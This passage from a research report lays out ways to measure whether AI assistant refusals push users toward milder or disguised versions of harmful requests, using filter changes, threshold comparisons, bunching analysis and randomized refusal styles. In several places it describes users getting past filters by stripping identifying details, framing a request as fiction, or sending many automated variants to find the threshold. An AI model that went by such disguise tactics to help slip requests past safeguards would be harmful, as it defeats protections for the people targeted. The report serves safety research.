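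The accuracy check was fairly lenient. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a judge that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level unless the correct rating was "severe." If Claude wrongly gave a severe rating to just one in 2,000 conversations, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe. Sharma and colleagues could study only single conversations because of privacy rules, and they excluded users who showed malicious intent. A study of how users soften or disguise harmful requests would need to link conversations and include those users.

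Google researchers have developed tools with a formal guarantee called differential privacy. The tools add random noise so that the published results would be nearly the same with or without any one record. *Urania* (2025) applies this to summaries like Clio's. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts conversations into detailed categories and publishes an artificial table with similar statistics. SHIP was designed for specific questions, and on such questions about WildChat, its results led to correct answers 53% to 63% of the time, compared with 6% to 7% for Urania's.

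SHIP did poorly when Chen and colleagues used it to identify which topics came up in a conversation and in what order. It failed to recover the longer sequences because each complete sequence was a separate category, and most were too rare to stand out from the noise. A change from a blunt request to a disguised one is also a sequence, and it may span several conversations.

A company could avoid this problem by labeling linked requests before it adds the noise. Each pair would get one of a few fixed labels, such as "same aim, milder wording," and the company would publish only the noisy totals. Outsiders could follow the shift over time without seeing anyone's messages. They would still have to trust the company's labels, unless the company let independent reviewers check a sample under the same access rules as its own safety staff.

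## What study would show that refusals caused the shift?

To find out whether refusals made requests milder, researchers must compare people whom an assistant refused with similar people whom it answered or refused in a different way, because even a perfect count of milder requests would not show why they had become milder. The five designs below could do this, and are listed roughly from weakest to strongest. No known study has used any of them to measure milder requests, so the evidence on how well they would work comes by analogy from social media and tax records, and indirectly from chat logs.

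### When a company changes its filter

The simplest design compares requests before and after a policy change, using a topic that the change didn't affect as a control:

effect = change in the affected topic − change in the control topic

Suppose a company loosens its biology filter. Before the change, 6% of people who ask a risky-sounding biology question follow it with a milder version, and afterward 3% do. Over the same weeks, the share for cybersecurity questions falls from 5% to 4%. Subtracting the 1-point drop for cybersecurity from the 3-point drop for biology gives an estimated effect of a 2-percentage-point drop.

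The launch of Claude Fable 5 would be hard to interpret because the model and its new safeguards arrived together on June 9, 2026, so there are no earlier Fable 5 requests to compare. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended the model on June 12 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1 with a stricter cybersecurity filter, which also flagged more harmless coding requests. If the wording of requests changed between June and July, the cause could be the filter, the publicity, or a difference between the users who came back and those who didn't.

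Anthropic also made its hidden limits on AI development requests visible that June. This change is a weak test of whether telling users about limits matters, because the hidden version lasted only days and affected very little traffic.

August 7 is a better date to study. Anthropic loosened only the biology filter that day, so cybersecurity could serve as the control. If refusals cause rewording, people should have reworded fewer biology questions afterward, relative to cybersecurity questions. Anthropic would need to follow people who were already using Fable 5, since the announcement may have attracted new biologists. The result would mostly apply to innocent people, because the update was meant to let harmless questions through.

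Requests can change even when the refusal rules stay the same. In Kireyev's data, one fixed version of GPT-4-Turbo refused 8.4% of risky prompts in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024, apparently because people were sending different prompts. A control topic helps only if, without a rule change, its requests would have changed in the same way as those on the topic being studied.

Only Anthropic could run the August comparison, and some of the data it needs may already be gone. Anthropic said at launch that it would delete business customers' Fable 5 traffic after 30 days in almost all cases. To study a policy change, a company therefore has to start scoring requests before it makes the change.

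### When some users get the new filter first

In a staggered rollout, a company introduces a filter in some regions or products before others. A researcher can then compare users with and without the filter in the same week, when both groups are seeing the same news.

The comparison is weak if the company chooses the rollout order, because it may start with the country where regulators are most worried or the product with the most abuse. With only two or three regions, a single local event could explain the whole difference. Users in the first region can also share the wording they learn with users in other regions before the filter arrives there, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

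Random assignment solves the first two problems. Grüning and Katsaros studied a trial of a filter that Nextdoor introduced in five waves between August and October 2022. Within each wave, members were assigned at random to get the filter or not.

An AI company could do the same when it loosens a filter. Before August 7, Anthropic was using an old biology filter and was about to release a narrower one. It could have given the narrower one to a random half of users a few weeks early. That would have been a randomized trial of refusing versus answering, and users would have received only help that Anthropic was about to offer everyone. But the trial would have shown little about people like Tom, whose requests Anthropic would refuse under either filter.

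### Just above and just below the threshold

Many filters give each request a score and block those above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.70, a researcher can compare what users do after requests that score 0.71 and 0.69. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this method with Facebook comments.

The study would need every request's score, the filter's threshold at the time, and the user's later requests. The company that operates the filter has all of this data, and an outside group could collect it by running its own filter in front of an open-weight model.

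Few requests score close to the threshold, so the design needs a lot of traffic. The seven-day estimate for Facebook users with no recent violations used data from 162,149 people whose comments scored within 0.05 of the deletion threshold. The result also applies only to borderline requests. Tom's blunt request for fake posts might score 0.98, and he might not react like someone whose request scored 0.71.

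Another difficulty is that content just below the threshold may still be restricted. Facebook hid comments that scored just under the deletion threshold, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could compare deletion only with hiding. Similarly, an AI model may itself refuse a request that barely passes the filter. Some users in the "answered" group would then have been refused too, and the estimated effect of refusals would be too small.

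### Do requests pile up under the line?

The threshold design assumes that people can't choose which side they land on. Economists check a similar assumption by looking for bunching, an unusual number of people right at a threshold that matters to them.

The best-known example is the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US payment to low-income workers that grows with earnings up to a certain point. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) found clear bunching around that point, but only among the self-employed, who report their own incomes. Wage earners have much less room to adjust their reported income because employers report wages directly to the tax authority.

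To measure bunching, a researcher estimates how many people would be near the threshold if it didn't exist:

excess = number observed near the threshold − number expected without it

Suppose a smooth curve through the rest of the data predicts 1,000 requests with scores between 0.65 and 0.70, and the company finds 1,300, an excess of 300. If these are first requests, some users have probably learned where the line is, and the comparison across the threshold is no longer fair. If people sent these requests after a refusal, the excess is evidence of rewording, but it doesn't show whether they meant harm or had a legitimate reason to ask, as a toxicologist might.

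The expected number is a guess at what the number would be without the threshold. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) explains that researchers can't use the data to determine the shape of the distribution without the threshold in the range where people bunch. An AI company is better placed than a tax researcher because it can run the filter on stored requests from before it began blocking anything.

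A lack of bunching shows much less, because people may not know where the threshold is. *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods* (Chetty, Friedman and Saez, 2012) found this for the tax credit. In Chicago, 6.5% of people claiming it were self-employed and reported exactly the income that earned the largest refund, compared with 0.6% in Rapid City, South Dakota. In earlier interviews with 42 families, 90% had heard of the credit, but only two families knew they had to earn a certain amount to get the most from it.

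People may also respond to a threshold without being able to hit it. Chetty and colleagues found that wage earners adjusted their earnings in places where the credit's rules were well known, but the changes were too spread out to form a visible spike. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) makes the general point that if people miss their target by varying amounts, there may be no spike even when many were aiming for it.

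Chatbot users have both problems. Tom can't see the filter's score and doesn't know the threshold. If he takes out Dana's name and says the request is for a novel, the score might fall from 0.98 to 0.15, far below the threshold. Thousands of people could disguise their requests this way without their scores bunching just below it. Bunching is most likely among automated users, because software can send hundreds of variants and find roughly where the threshold is.

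The tax research also suggests a problem with the August comparison. People who moved to areas with a lot of bunching began to report incomes that earned larger refunds, but people who moved away didn't stop when they left. Users who learned cautious wording in July may likewise have kept using it after Anthropic loosened the filter, so unchanged requests in August wouldn't show that refusals had never affected them.

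### The same prompt, refused and answered

A researcher could also reuse Kireyev's comparison of refused and answered versions of the same prompt, but measure whether the user's next message has the same aim and milder wording, rather than just whether the user sent another message.

A study could start with the WildChat logs, which include timestamps and hashed IP addresses that LMSYS-Chat-1M lacks. According to Kireyev, labeling refusals costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, but judging each request's aim and wording would cost more.

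The researcher should use only the first time each person sends a prompt, then look for milder versions in all their later conversations. In one case, the same address submitted a jailbreak prompt twice in a month, and the model refused it once and answered it once. If the refusal came first, the user may have resubmitted the prompt because it was refused, so the answered conversation isn't an independent comparison.

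This would leave much less data. Even Kireyev's largest group has only about 5,900 refusals, and most of its conversations come from repeat users. In the GPT-3.5-turbo group, allowing for repeat users made the standard error more than six times as large.

This design works only where chance affects whether a prompt is refused, so it suits refusals that a model writes itself. The threshold design is better for a separate filter that gives the same prompt the same score every time, because the filter's decisions don't vary by chance. Prompts that a model always refuses also can't be studied this way, since there are no answered cases to compare them with, and these prompts probably include many of the most harmful ones.

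As in Kireyev's study, a hidden difference between users could still bias the result. For example, experienced users might get fewer refusals and also be better at rewording requests.

### Randomizing how the assistant refuses

A randomized trial removes that problem. A company can't ethically answer harmful requests at random, but it can refuse everyone and vary how. Tom might get any of these replies to his request for fake posts about theft:

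| Group | Reply |
|---|---|
| **Flat refusal** | "I can't help with that." |
| **Explanation** | "I can't help with that, because it makes a false accusation against a real person." |
| **Offered alternative** | "I can't help with that, but I can help you write an honest review." |

Zheng and colleagues tested similar replies in their survey, but they gave participants prewritten questions and recorded only how people rated the answers. A trial with real users would work like this:

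1. When a user first sends a request that the assistant would refuse anyway, software randomly assigns that person to a group.
2. The user gets the same style of refusal from then on, because switching styles would blur the comparison.
3. Judges who don't know the group record the aim of the original request, using only what the user wrote before the refusal.
4. The judges then find the user's next message within seven days, in any conversation, and decide whether it has the same aim and milder wording.
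5. The researcher compares the share of everyone in each group who sent such a message.

A user who sends nothing counts as a "no" in step 5. Leaving these users out because they have no message to judge can reverse the result. Suppose each group has 1,000 people.

| | Flat refusal | Offered alternative |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrote again** | 200 | 400 |
| **Same aim, milder wording** | 100 | 120 |
| **Share of those who wrote again** | 50% | 30% |
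| **Share of everyone** | 10% | 12% |

Offering an alternative led 20 more people to send a milder request. But it also kept many casual users in the conversation, most of whom asked about something else. A researcher who looked only at people who wrote again would conclude that the offer made milder requests less common.

The researcher can avoid this problem by looking separately at people whose original request was clearly harmful. The judges classify that request from messages sent before the refusal, so the style of refusal can't affect who is included. Random assignment also gives each group about the same share of toxicologists and novelists.

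The judges need a rule for short replies. If the assistant offers to help with an honest review and Tom answers "yes, do that," they should score his message as a request for the review. They should also record whether he softened the request or disguised it, since both can count as milder wording.

The trial can't show how many people would have sent a milder request if the assistant had answered them. If 10% of people in each of the three groups sent one, the style of refusal would make little difference, but refusing at all might still matter a lot. To find out, researchers would need the comparison of identical prompts or an early random release of a looser filter.

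### How many people it would take

The usual formula for comparing two shares is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares who send a milder request. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 10% to 12%:

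n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,840

A researcher would recruit roughly 3,900 people per group, which includes a small allowance for unusable records and is far more than the survey experiments had. Nahar and colleagues divided 599 people among five conditions, or about 120 in each. With groups of that size, a trial could reliably detect a rise from 10% only if the rate reached about 23%.

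Even 3,900 may be too few, because in Kireyev's logs fewer than about 10% of refusals seem to lead to a milder request in the next message. Judges also make mistakes, which shrink the measured difference between the groups.

| Situation | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Rise from 10% to 12%, comparing two groups | 3,840 |
| Same rise, with a stricter test because three groups allow three comparisons | 5,100 |
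| Milder requests are rarer, rising from 2% to 2.4% | 21,100 |
| Rise from 10% to 12%, but judges correctly classify only 74% of cases of each kind | 36,600 |

The last row uses the accuracy of the AI judge that compared aims in the earlier example. Better judges would save more effort than almost any other improvement. If they identified 90% of real cases and wrongly counted only 2% of the others as real, the trial would need about 5,200 people per group.

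### What each result would mean

A study could compare refused users with similar users whom the assistant answered, and track what both groups ask elsewhere. Here, migration means keeping the harmful aim but moving to milder wording, by disguising the request or splitting it into parts.

| Conclusion | Same aim, milder wording | Severity, judged from the whole account | Same aim at other providers |
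|---|---|---|---|
| **Migration** | More common after a refusal | About the same as the original request | No increase |
| **Softening** | More common after a refusal | Lower than the original request | No increase |
| **Exit** | No increase, and more people stop writing | Nothing new to judge | More common after a refusal |
| **Giving up** | No increase, and more people stop writing | Nothing new to judge | No increase |
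| **No effect** | No difference | No difference | No difference |

Users respond differently to refusals, so real results would probably show a mixture of effects. If the average request became milder but individual users weren't sending milder follow-ups more often, the likely cause would be a composition effect.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't by itself show that refusals have no effect. With 3,900 people per group and about 10% sending milder requests in each, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points either way, so an estimate of zero would make a 2-point rise unlikely. With 400 people per group, the margin would be about 4 points, and a 2-point rise would remain plausible even with an estimate of zero.

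One company's records can't distinguish users who switch to another company's model after a refusal from users who give up. Products that offer several companies' models are a partial solution, since their operators can see whether a user switches models. Researchers could also pay volunteers to share their browsing or chat histories, as Chen and colleagues did when they studied YouTube viewing. But people planning fraud are unlikely to volunteer, and those who do may behave better than usual. AI companies could match accounts with one another, but this would mean sharing sensitive information about people who mostly did nothing wrong.

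### Consent and access to the data

Kireyev points out that a trial comparing refusals with answers would mean deliberately complying with risky prompts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raise a similar objection to randomized moderation on social media, where unmoderated posts can hurt other people and malicious users could exploit the gaps. A trial that varies only the style of refusal avoids most of this danger.

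An explanation may still teach Tom which detail to remove. The company should leave the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, out of the study and stop using any refusal style that clearly leads to more successful disguises. Someone who mentions suicide should get the best available response, not a randomly chosen one.

Consent is also difficult, because if the company told Tom it was studying how he rewords refused requests, he would probably word them differently. A research chatbot could ask all its users to agree in advance to experiments with the wording of replies, without describing this particular experiment. A commercial company would need at least an independent ethics review and a way for users to opt out.

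An outside group could run the trial without an AI company's help. Kireyev notes that businesses building on another company's model can't control when it refuses. They could still detect a refusal and show the user a different version. Finding enough people would be harder, because three groups of 3,900 would require 11,700 people who had each been refused, and the GPT-3.5-turbo group in Kireyev's data had 10,130 users in total.

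The large AI companies have enough users to run the trial, but they also have an interest in the result. A company could publish its outcome measure and analysis plan before the trial starts and let outside researchers check a sample of the labels. It could release only totals to protect users' privacy.

European law may soon give outside researchers another way to get data from OpenAI. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. Search Engine Journal reports that the duties include giving vetted researchers access to data for some research on systemic risks. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

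The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, and it isn't yet clear whether researchers could get linked records of refused requests. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the decision to be answered only as the Commission begins supervising the service. Access to the records would help only with the designs that use existing data. For the randomized trial, researchers would still need a company willing to vary its refusals or a research chatbot whose refusals they could vary themselves.
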